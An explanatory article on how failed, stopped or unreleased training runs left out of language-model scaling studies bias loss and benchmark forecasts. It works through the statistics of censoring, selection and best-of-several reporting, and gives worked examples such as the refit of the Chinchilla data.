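# Failed and stopped training runs in scaling studies: how leaving them out biases forecasts, and how to record them

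## What a scaling study measures and how training runs end

In a scaling study, researchers train language models of several sizes, measure how well each predicts text, and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to forecast how well a much larger model will do before they pay to train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest models cost so much that a laboratory can usually train one only once.

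Scaling studies fit curves to data points from training runs, but not every run produces one. Some runs diverge, some end when hardware fails, and people stop others. Many of these runs are missing from the fit. How much this distorts a forecast depends on how each run ended and what is being forecast.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

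The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.17 corresponds to a typical p of about 11%. Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For the usual architecture with N parameters and D training tokens, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND.

A training run is one attempt to train a model with a stated recipe (architecture, data and optimiser settings). An attempt counts as a run once it is launched, whether or not it finishes.

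### The standard law and how analysts extrapolate it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, training data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the inherent unpredictability of natural text.
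- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size. A sets how large the penalty is, and α how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the matching penalty for finite data and a finite number of training steps.

The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues found the five constants by training over 400 models and searching for the values that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss. They measured the misfit with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large misses, so a run with an odd result affects the fitted curve less.

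Their published constants turned out to be slightly wrong, partly through rounding and partly because the fitting algorithm had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a figure and refitted the law to 240 of them. They set aside five runs with unexplained high losses. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give the following predictions:

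| Parameters N | Tokens D | Compute (FLOPs) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10^19 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 2.81 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Extrapolation means fitting the constants on runs like those in the top row and using them to predict the bottom row. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated to the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and concluded that a model a quarter of the size with four times the data would use the same compute better. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. This result tested how to split compute between size and data more than it tested the exact loss.

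The exact loss is harder to predict. In the bottom row, only about 0.16 of the predicted 1.97 is reducible, and the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the floor E alone is 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible part. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the same runs and got a floor of 0.45 from the standard law and 0.03 from their own variant. They attribute the difference to none of the runs being large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor.

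A good fit within the data is only weak evidence that a scaling law will hold at larger scale. On another grid of runs, Videau and colleagues found that the standard law explained 99.2% of the variance within the range it was fitted on, but its predictions for three runs with about ten times more compute were off by 5% on average. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed data that two curves fit almost equally well, though the curves diverge widely at larger scale. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely span. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50.

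Scaling laws are fitted to so few points that each one can affect the result. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) estimated more than 1,000 laws and found that the best error to expect is typically 4%, roughly what changing a model's random starting values can produce by itself. They also found that a single badly behaved model can make a law's predictions much less accurate. Researchers therefore have an honest reason to leave out odd runs, but the forecast is sensitive to which ones they leave out.

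### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people outside a laboratory care less about a model's loss than about its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Forecasting that score usually takes two steps, as Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), shows. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs and fitted a line from compute to the loss on the correct benchmark answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, adding older Llama 2 models to cover the upper part of the curve. Meta combined the two fits to forecast the accuracy of a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast was slightly too low on the benchmark that Meta shows, a set of science questions called ARC Challenge.

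Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that models with equal loss tend to score similarly on downstream tasks but call the relationship "far from absolute". On one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts only when the largest model in the fit used at least about 1% of the target model's compute.

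Studies that predict benchmark scores can also exclude finished runs because of their results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss, but its fit includes only runs that score at least five percentage points above random guessing. The stated reason is that scores near chance are noisy.

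### Eight ways for a run to end

A hardware crash ends a training run only if nobody resumes it. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three needed significant manual work. The rest only delayed training, because the system regularly saves the model's state in files called checkpoints and can resume from the last one.

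Engineers also often resume a run after trouble in the training itself. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists three reasons for restarting a job: an error, an anomaly such as a sudden spike in the loss, and a process that hangs. If engineers go back to a checkpoint and keep the same recipe, the run continues. If they lower the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's adjustments) to get past a spike, it makes more sense to say that one run ended in divergence and another began.

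| How the run ended | What the analyst still knows |
|---|---|
| Completed | The final loss and the whole curve leading to it |
| Hardware crash, never resumed | The curve up to the last measurement |
| Divergence | The outcome: this recipe failed at this size, and at what point |
| Stopped by a tuning rule | The early curve, and that the run trailed its rivals when the rule was applied |
| Abandoned for weak results | The curve so far, and that somebody judged it poor, often by no written standard |
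| Out of budget | The curve so far; the reason for the cut may or may not have to do with the results |
| Stopped for safety | The curve so far, and the finding that led to the stop |
| Completed but never released | Everything, inside the laboratory; outside it, perhaps not even that the run took place |

A tuning rule here is an automatic procedure that starts runs with different settings, compares them early and stops the worse ones to save compute.

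A diverged run and a run stopped by a power failure can look alike in a spreadsheet, since neither has a usable final loss. A diverged run is one whose loss blows up or stops improving because optimisation has failed. Its result is bad, and the analyst knows this even when the loss has overflowed and there is no sensible number to enter. When a power failure stops a run, its final loss is unknown and might have been excellent. An analyst who treats a diverged run as missing in effect assumes that its loss would have been close to those of its neighbours on the curve, when it was actually far worse.

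Published filters do not always keep the two apart. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, gathered thousands of public training logs to predict loss from the full recipe. They dropped all unfinished runs, whatever the cause. They also dropped runs that ended with a loss above 4, or more than 0.3 above the best run of the same size and data, and runs whose loss climbed too steeply for a stretch. The 0.3 margin is wide, nearly the whole reducible loss of the 7-billion-parameter model in the table of predictions, but a run can finish normally and still exceed it because its settings were poor. Zhang and colleagues note that their method needs suboptimal runs to learn from. Their filter removes the worst of those runs.

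### Censoring, truncation and the reasons for stopping

Statisticians distinguish results that are partly hidden from cases that are missing altogether. The analyst knows that a censored run exists, but knows only that its final result lies above or below some value, or beyond the last measurement. Take a run planned for 140 billion tokens that loses power after 84 billion, with the loss at 2.34. If training was healthy, the loss would have kept falling, so the final value lies below 2.34. The 2.34 cannot be used as the result of a run planned to stop at 84 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that mid-run losses are too high for this when the learning rate follows a schedule set for a longer run.

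Truncated data omit some runs entirely, and the analyst does not know that those runs existed. Suppose a laboratory launches 55 runs, its logging system deletes the 15 that fail on their first day, and an outside researcher downloads the remaining 40 curves. The files contain no sign of the other 15. Whether a run is censored or lost to truncation therefore depends on who is analyzing the data. If a company finishes a model and never announces it, its staff have a complete observation, but outsiders do not know that the run is missing from their data.

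The cause of a stop matters as much as what remains visible. An informative stop has a cause related to the result the run would have reached. A tuning rule that kills the worse half of its runs at a quarter of the way is a plain example, because runs that trail early tend to finish behind as well. An uninformative stop has no such relation: a substation fails, and every run in the building goes down, good and bad together. For a fit that already takes N and D into account, the condition is

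P(stop | N, D, final loss) = P(stop | N, D)

where "final loss" means the loss the run would have reached if left alone. The condition does not require all runs to be equally at risk. Large runs occupy more chips for longer and so meet more hardware faults, and that does no harm to this equation as long as faults strike promising and poor runs of the same size at the same rate.

Applying this test to real stops takes care because the label on a stop can hide its cause. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, lists numerical overflow and exploding gradients (runaway adjustments to the parameters) among the instabilities of large models. Either can end a job in what looks like a software crash. A budget cut is uninformative if the financial year ended, but informative if a manager took the money from the project that was doing badly. Safety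 stops may well be informative in the opposite direction from tuning rules, if strong capabilities alarm the people doing the safety testing.

### Ten launches and three questions

In an invented example, a laboratory launches ten runs, each with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, for which the law above predicts a loss of 2.17. The first seven runs are candidates for release, and the other three are only for testing settings.

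| Run | Purpose | Ending | Last measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release candidate | Completed, released | 2.16 |
| 2 | Release candidate | Completed, released | 2.20 |
| 3 | Release candidate | Completed, never released | 2.13 |
| 4 | Release candidate | Diverged | 6.90 |
| 5 | Release candidate | Hardware crash at 60% | 2.34 |
| 6 | Release candidate | Stopped for safety at 80% | 2.22 |
| 7 | Release candidate | Abandoned for weak results at 50% | 2.51 |
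| 8 | Settings test | Completed | 2.19 |
| 9 | Settings test | Stopped by a tuning rule at 25% | 2.68 |
| 10 | Settings test | Out of budget at 70% | 2.29 |

Each forecast predicts a target quantity, and each target quantity has its own denominator. The denominator is all the launched runs that could have supplied a result for that quantity, regardless of how those runs ended.

If the target is the result of a completed run, the study measures the loss a run reaches, given that it finishes. Only runs 1, 2, 3 and 8 provide data for this, so the denominator is four. Their average loss is 2.17, which matches the law's prediction.

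Someone deciding whether to pay for another attempt needs to know how launched runs turn out, so all ten launches count. Four of them produced a finished model with a loss of 2.20 or better. It is less certain how many would have done so if nothing had cut them short. Run 4 failed on its own, and five others stopped before anyone could see their results, so the number could be anywhere from four to nine, though the curve for run 7 makes nine unlikely.

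The third target is the result of the best released model, which is what the public eventually sees. Here it is 2.16, from run 1. Run 3 did better but was not released. The denominator is the seven release candidates, because the published figure is the best result among the models released from those seven attempts. A forecast of the next such figure has to account for how many attempts there will be and how the laboratory chooses among them. An outsider sees only two models and could easily use two as the denominator.

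A scaling law fitted only to runs that finished and were kept (a completed-only fit) would pass through 2.17 at this size. That number is right for completed runs, but it leaves out the six in ten launches that produced no finished model, and it does not describe the best of seven candidates. A real study also fits its curve across many sizes, and both the share of missing runs and the reasons they are missing may change from one size to the next.

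## Working out which way missing runs push a forecast

Whether missing runs push a forecast up or down depends on whether the good or the bad runs are missing, and on whether they go missing more often at large scale than at small. A straight-line version of the scaling law is enough to work out both the direction and the size of the bias.

### A trend line with scatter

Suppose an analyst already knows the floor and subtracts it from every loss. For a run with compute C, let y be the natural logarithm of the reducible loss that remains. The scaling law then becomes a straight line with scatter around it:

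y = a − b ln C + ε

- a sets the level of the line.
- b is the slope. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.
- ε is the distance between a run and the trend. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and spread σ, and a positive ε means a worse run. With σ = 0.05, a typical run lands about 5% above or below the trend.

The analyst can only fit the runs that are left. At a given compute, their average is

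mean(y | C, kept) = a − b ln C + mean(ε | C, kept)

The last term is the bias. If it is zero at every scale, the fitted line is right on average. A forecast is optimistic if it predicts a lower loss than runs will reach, and pessimistic if it predicts a higher one. Unless stated otherwise, the forecast target is the average result of all runs launched at the larger scale.

### Runs that go missing because of their size

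Some stops depend only on a run's compute, such as when a laboratory cancels its largest run because it has run out of money. These stops are uninformative, so the mean of ε among the remaining runs stays at zero and leaving out the stopped runs doesn't bias the forecast.

Leaving out the largest run makes the forecast less precise. For example, if a study has one run at each of four scales, each ten times the last, and forecasts performance at 100 times the largest scale, the standard error of the fitted line at that target is 1.64σ with all four runs and 2.89σ without the largest, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single run.

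All this assumes the formula is right. If the true curve bends, a line fitted to the small runs has a different slope from one fitted to all runs, and losing the large runs does cause bias. For the same reason, dropping runs by size can sometimes help. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) left out the two shortest training lengths at every model size because short runs fit the law poorly, and their predictions for larger models improved noticeably. They excluded runs only by training length, so the exclusions could not favour lucky runs.

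In the full law, which has separate terms for parameters and data, the forecast also depends on which combinations of the two remain. If every remaining run has the same number of tokens per parameter, both penalties shrink together as models grow, and the fit can barely separate them. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the uncertainty on the separate coefficients then grows sharply, even when the formula is correct. They trained about 1,900 small models and found that more varied designs predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed their test for enough variety. A laboratory that loses all its longest runs to budget cuts could have the same problem, even if it never dropped a run because of its results.

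### Runs that go missing because of their results

Now suppose the laboratory drops every run that lands more than c above the trend. The average ε among the survivors is

mean(ε | ε < c) = −σ · φ(c/σ) / Φ(c/σ)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. The formula averages z over the part of the distribution that contains the surviving runs. The integral of z·φ(z) up to any point equals −φ at that point, and dividing by Φ at the same point turns the total into an average. This average is always negative, so the surviving runs look better than the trend.

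| Share of runs dropped, worst first | Survivors' mean lies below the trend by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20σ |
| 25% | 0.42σ |
| 50% | 0.80σ |
| 75% | 1.27σ |
| 90% | 1.75σ |

If the laboratory drops the same share of runs at every scale, and σ is also constant across scales, every point on the line moves down by the same amount, so the line has the right slope but is too low. With σ = 0.05 and half the runs dropped, the forecast of reducible loss is 3.9% too low however far the analyst extrapolates.

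When the share of runs dropped rises with compute, the error grows as the forecast extends further. Let b = 0.05 and σ = 0.05. Suppose the laboratory keeps every run at the smallest scale but drops every run above the trend at a scale three decades higher, perhaps because large runs are expensive and managers lose patience with poor ones. The mean of the surviving runs at the larger scale is then 0.798σ, or 0.040, too low. The analyst draws a line through the two averages and extends it by two more decades.

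| Compute relative to the smallest scale | True trend in y | What the analyst has | Reducible loss: true, then analyst's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (all runs) | 1.000, 1.000 |
| 1,000 | −0.345 | −0.385 (survivors) | 0.708, 0.680 |
| 100,000 | −0.576 | −0.642 (forecast) | 0.562, 0.526 |

Three decades is 6.91 in natural logarithms, so the slope becomes 0.05 + 0.040/6.91 = 0.0558. The upper data point is three decades above the smallest scale and the target is five, so the error grows by a factor of 5/3, from 0.040 to 0.066. The predicted reducible loss is about 6.4% too low. On the true trend, reaching that loss would take e^(0.066/0.05), or about 3.8 times, as much compute as predicted.

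Launching more runs would not remove the bias. If the laboratory had launched a thousand runs at each scale and dropped them by the same rule, the standard error would shrink but the line would stay in the wrong place. The remaining points would also look more orderly than the full set, because those at the upper scale scatter by only 0.60σ.

Limiting the forecast to runs that survive reduces its optimism but does not remove it. If the laboratory drops the worse half at the target scale too, the survivors there will average 0.040 below the trend. The line predicts 0.066 below, an overestimate of the improvement equivalent to 1.7 times the compute. Extending the line assumes that the one-off improvement from dropping runs is part of a continuing trend.

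Dropping bad runs at the smallest scale makes the forecast more pessimistic, because it lowers the small-scale end of the line and flattens the slope. In this layout, the forecast becomes pessimistic overall once the mean of the remaining runs has shifted more than 2.5 times as far at the small scale as at the large one. Dropping the worst half of the small runs and the worst 10% of the large ones is enough, since the means then shift by 0.80σ and 0.20σ, a ratio of about four.

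With more than two scales, each point has its own weight in the forecast. Lourie and colleagues give the weight for a straight-line fit:

weight = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S

K is the number of scales, u the logarithm of compute at a given scale, ū the average of u over all scales, u* the logarithm of compute at the target, and S the sum of (u − ū)² over all scales. For scales at 0, 1, 2 and 3 decades and a target at 5, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. Leaving out bad runs at the top scale therefore biases the forecast most. If the analyst in the example had complete data at all three lower scales, the compute error would fall from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.8.

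*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split between a wrong level and a wrong slope in a popular method that trains several model sizes at each compute budget and fits a parabola to find the best one. The simulations used noiseless data and an off-centre range of model sizes. When the range was off by the same factor at every budget, the method recovered the exponent exactly and only the level was wrong. When the offset grew from nothing at the smallest budget to threefold at the largest, the exponent was wrong too. The simulations had no missing runs, but the algebra is the same as it is for missing runs.

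These results apply when the floor is known. If the analyst estimates it from the same runs, unusually good results at the largest scale can also lower the estimated floor. That effect is hard to predict. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes and got widely different floors.

### When the strongest runs go missing

The signs reverse if the missing runs are the ones below the trend, for example because they were stopped for safety reasons or because a company kept its best model for internal use.

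If we keep the same numbers as before but drop every run that does better than the trend at the upper scale, the mean of the remaining runs there is 0.040 too high and the slope falls to 0.0442. Two orders of magnitude beyond that scale, the predicted reducible loss is about 6.9% too high. The capability forecast is therefore too low, and a laboratory could reach the predicted loss with 3.8 times less compute than forecast.

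A laboratory can be missing both its worst and its best runs. If engineers abandon the worst tenth and managers withhold the best tenth, the two shifts cancel and the fitted line stays in place. The scatter still shrinks, so the forecast is right but its error bar is too narrow. If the two shares differ at a given scale, the larger one determines which way the results shift there.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

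A laboratory that trains ten equally promising models and reports the best one has dropped nine runs. None of them needs to have failed.

For n runs with independent results, the chance that all of them are above some value is the chance for one run, raised to the power n. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected best result. With normal scatter, the expected best is 0.56σ better than the mean for two runs, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. The gain keeps growing with n, but more and more slowly.

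If n is the same at every scale, only the level of the fitted line shifts, but if n grows with compute, the extra attempts make scaling look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory trains one model at the smallest scale and reports the best of ten at 1,000 times the compute, again with b and σ at 0.05. The fitted slope rises from 0.05 to 0.061. At a further 100 times the compute, the line puts the reducible loss of an average run 12% too low, and the run would need 13 times as much compute to reach the forecast loss. Even as a forecast for the best of ten runs at that scale, the line is about 5% too low.

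Laboratories usually make more attempts at small scale, where runs take less compute. If an analyst uses the best of a hundred small runs and a single large run, the slope falls to 0.032 and the forecast is about 9% too high. The analyst needs the number of attempts at each scale to know which of these cases applies.

Attempts that use different settings behave differently from repeats of one recipe. A search for a good learning rate has an optimum that more attempts can beat only by luck. Lourie and colleagues show that, without noise, the expected gap between the best of M random attempts and the optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. By their calculation, 100 attempts with γ = 2 get as close to the optimum as 14 attempts with γ = 1, or 858 with γ = 3.

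They also found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow. A study can therefore try many more settings on small models than on large ones without necessarily changing the slope of the line. They tried 867 settings at 4 million parameters and 64 at 268 million.

Trying too few settings also biases a forecast, even if the study reports every run. With only 4 settings per scale, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are the hardest to tune, so a small search is likely to leave them furthest above their optimum. That raises the small-model end of the fitted line, which makes the slope too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

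### Is the noise large enough to matter?

The obvious objection to the 3.8-times example is that it assumes too much spread between runs. If repeated runs of one recipe give nearly the same loss, choosing among them can hardly change the forecast.

Measurements of seed variance support this. A seed is the number that fixes a model's random starting values or the order of its data, so changing it shows how much a result depends on chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), eight sizes of translation model, each trained with four seeds, had average standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the test set.

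Dividing these figures by the reducible loss makes them comparable with σ. The refitted law from the previous section gives a reducible loss of about 2.5 for a 300-million-parameter model with that much data, so 0.0082 corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.003. With that σ, the compute error in the example shrinks from a factor of 3.8 to about 1.09.

The example's slope is also shallow. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the exponent of compute is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18 with the refitted constants. With that steeper slope, even σ = 0.05 puts the compute estimate off by a factor of only about 1.45, because a given improvement takes less extra compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the 6.4% error in reducible loss is about 0.01 in a total loss of 1.97. That is about 0.5%, far below the 4% error that Choshen and colleagues consider typical of a good scaling law.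 The objection is therefore right for healthy repeats of one tuned recipe at small scale.

It is less convincing at large scale, because σ is a relative spread. If seeds still moved the loss by 0.008 in a 70-billion-parameter model, whose reducible loss is only 0.16, σ would be 0.05, exactly the value in the example. Whether the noise shrinks along with the reducible loss is unsettled:

- Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that noise in the training updates falls roughly in step with reducible loss as models grow. That would keep σ about constant. Their transformers had only 10 to 80 million parameters and learned from images and chess games.
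- Czech and colleagues looked at the scatter around fitted curves in six real experiments and found no strong evidence that it changes with compute. If the absolute scatter stays constant while reducible loss falls, σ grows. They had removed outliers first, however, and their scatter includes more than seed noise.

Measurements of seed-to-seed variation also tend to describe healthy runs, and a standard deviation from five runs can easily miss a rare failure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 smaller runs did. If two outliers were equally likely to be any of the 50 runs, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, so this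 is only a hint that bad runs become more common with scale.

Dropping a few very bad runs can shift the average more than dropping many runs that are worse only because of ordinary noise. If a fifth of the runs at some scale end up 0.3 worse in y than the others, dropping them lowers the average by 0.06. If the runs differ only by noise with σ = 0.003, dropping the worse half lowers the average by only 0.002.

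The largest spread comes from differences between recipes. Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random from wide ranges and measured loss in bits per character. Only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. Very roughly, 0.1 bits per character is 0.3 in loss per token, or 0.2 in y for a model of the larger size, and most settings fell short of the best loss by more than that. The ranges were far wider than an experienced team would try on an expensive run, so the results overstate the spread among serious candidates. Even so, when a tuning rule or a manager chooses among different recipes, the relevant σ is many times the seed noise.

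The assumption of a constant σ also fails, because the spread between recipes narrows as scale increases. Even if a laboratory drops the same share of its recipes at every scale, such as the worse half, the mean of the remaining recipes shifts more at small scale, where the spread is wider, and the fitted slope comes out too shallow.

Benchmark scores are noisier, which makes selection easy to overlook. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that across three seeds of the same model, the average score on a group of tasks varied by 0.5 points, while the score on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation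 of 0.1 points, but the score on one of them varied by 1.7.

A range of 1.6 points across three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9, although three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. With that spread, the best of ten identical runs would score about 1.5 points above their average. This effect is much smaller for a forecast based on a broad average of benchmarks than for one based on a single test.

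Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can be even more erratic. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), runs on two small data sets often diverged and scored about the same as always guessing the most common answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance from retraining was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. Both results matter for forecasts of a released model's scores, because companies fine-tune their models before release, but neither measures noise in pretraining.

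### Direction of the bias for each reason

The table assumes that the analyst leaves the runs out without correcting for them. The forecast is for the average launched run at a larger scale.

| Why the run is missing | Direction of the bias | Condition under which the direction holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware crash, never resumed | None, but a wider error | Faults strike good and poor runs of the same size equally often, and the formula is right |
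| Divergence | Optimistic | Divergence does not become much rarer as compute grows |
| Stopped by a tuning rule | Optimistic | Early losses predict final ones, and the rule does not improve the small-scale average much more than the large-scale one; otherwise pessimistic |
| Abandoned for weak results | Optimistic | The runs really were heading for worse results, and staff abandon at least as large a share at large scale |
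| Out of budget | None, but a wider error | The cut had nothing to do with results; optimistic if managers cut the weakest large runs first |
| Stopped for safety | Pessimistic | Stronger models trigger more stops, and stops become more common with scale |
| Completed but never released | Pessimistic | The company withholds its strongest large models; optimistic if it shelves its weakest ones |
| Completed, but a better run of the same size took its place | Optimistic | The number of attempts stays level or grows with compute; pessimistic if it falls steeply |

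## Checking what a published scaling study left out

To tell which way missing runs push a published forecast, a reader first has to find out which runs are missing. Four checks do most of the work:

1. Count the runs that the researchers launched, the runs that finished and the runs in the fit.
2. Find the rule for leaving runs out, and see whether it refers to a run's design (its size or number of tokens, for example) or to its result.
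3. Look for signs that the researchers chose the rule before they saw the results, such as a threshold in the methods section or a dated plan.
4. If the data are public, refit the curve with and without the excluded runs and compare the two forecasts at the target scale. Goodness of fit is a poor guide here, because dropping awkward points usually improves it.

Excluding runs by their design is safer than excluding them by their results, but in both cases it matters whether researchers chose the rule before seeing the results. If they notice that their shortest runs did badly and then write a rule against short runs, it will remove the same points as a rule against bad results.

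### What scaling papers disclose

The survey by Li and colleagues indicates how often readers can carry out these checks. Of its 51 papers, 45 contain a quantified scaling law, 40 describe the training and 28 describe the curve fitting. Only 17 come with scores or model checkpoints, so readers can refit the curves for at most a third of the papers.

Li and colleagues also recorded whether each paper's fit used only a subset of the data. Their entries add up as follows:

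| Subset of data used | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not specified | 22 |
| No subset | 16 |
| Not applicable | 7 |
| A named subset | 5 |
| Blank | 1 |

A paper marked "not specified" may have used every run or dropped half of them. The five named subsets were chosen in different ways. Two teams used rules about design, with one dropping its smallest models and the other its early checkpoints. Another team removed outliers that performed badly, and a fourth trimmed extreme values. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the lowest-loss model at each level of compute, along with the last 15% of checkpoints, so part of their selection resembles reporting the best of several attempts.

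Even a "no subset" entry needs checking against the paper. The paper by Besiroglu and colleagues is listed as "no subset", although its main fit left out five of 245 points.

The counts need care too, because a data point is not always a run. For the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, the survey lists 200 to 450 training runs but up to 1,500 data points, since one run can supply several checkpoints. For a 2024 paper by Porian and colleagues, it lists 16 runs and 12 data points. That paper's law uses values interpolated between checkpoints, so the two numbers need not match, and the difference does not by itself show that four runs are missing.

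Li and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers, with questions about how many models the researchers trained, whether they used all the data points they collected and whether they dropped any outliers. It has no question about runs that started and never finished, so researchers could complete it without revealing how many runs they launched.

To test how much the choice of runs matters, Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to different subsets of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Leaving out every model above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters. Keeping poorly tuned runs made much less difference. A fit to runs at all learning rates nearly matched a fit to only the best run for each model size and amount of data. However, most configurations were trained at just three learning rates, one of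 which was the best they had found. Even the worse runs were therefore probably tuned fairly well, so the result is weak evidence about runs that fail outright.

### An exclusion made after the results

Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, report an exclusion that changed their result. To measure how much an image model improves with more satellite imagery, they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on each of six data sets, ranging from 5,000 to a million images. Three of these runs got stuck at a high loss after the first 5,000 steps. The researchers judged them to be optimisation failures, left them out of the curve and planned to rerun them with other random seeds.

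On logarithmic axes, a straight line through all six results has an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 0.18. A line through the three remaining results has an R² of 0.94. Neither fit is good evidence of a trend by itself. Almost any three points lie fairly close to some line, and three unrelated points would reach 0.94 about 16% of the time. Six unrelated points would reach 0.18 about 40% of the time.

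Wickrema and colleagues suggest using the fitted curve to plan data collection, so the exact slope matters. Their slope is 0.03, which means ten times as many images cut the loss by about 7%. If the loss has no floor, a 10% cut would take about 34 times as many images, or about 14 times as many if the slope were 0.04. Three runs are too few to distinguish these slopes with any confidence.

The methods section gives no rule for excluding runs from this fit, so the researchers probably decided which to exclude after seeing the loss curves. In their favour, the failures are visible in those curves without reference to the fit, so they could exclude the failed runs without picking the three points that fitted best.

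The planned reruns would show whether the failures came from unlucky seeds. Rerunning only the failures would also introduce a new selection effect, because only the bad results could be replaced. The original six launches are therefore still the right ones to count when estimating how launched runs turn out. Three failures in six launches are compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 88%.

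The same paper has a clearer rule for selecting learning rates. Wickrema and colleagues first tried eight in short runs and discarded any that produced loss spikes, oscillation or growing gradients (the values the optimiser uses to adjust the parameters). They then tried three in longer runs, and one worked best. But these tests used a different training method and a smaller model than the six scaling runs, so they gave only limited assurance that the larger model would train properly.

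The paper's list of contributions and its conclusion also don't mention the exclusion. Both present a predictable relationship between data and loss, although half of the runs did not follow it. Anyone checking a scaling study therefore has to read the results section and the captions.

### Putting the outliers back

Besiroglu and colleagues repeated their fit to the Chinchilla data with the five excluded runs included, so readers can compare the two results.

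The five runs used around 10^19 FLOPs each and had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation is around 20. At that compute, a ratio this low means the models had more than 2 billion parameters and trained on less than about 800 million tokens. Some large models in this group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute.

The researchers describe the excluded points as outliers they noticed in the data, so they decided to exclude them after seeing the results. A rule set in advance against runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter would have been reasonable, since the standard formula may not hold so far from normal practice.

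The table compares the two fits, with standard errors in brackets. The last row applies each set of published constants to a model of Chinchilla's size.

| | Five runs dropped | Five runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 240 | 245 |
| Floor E | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
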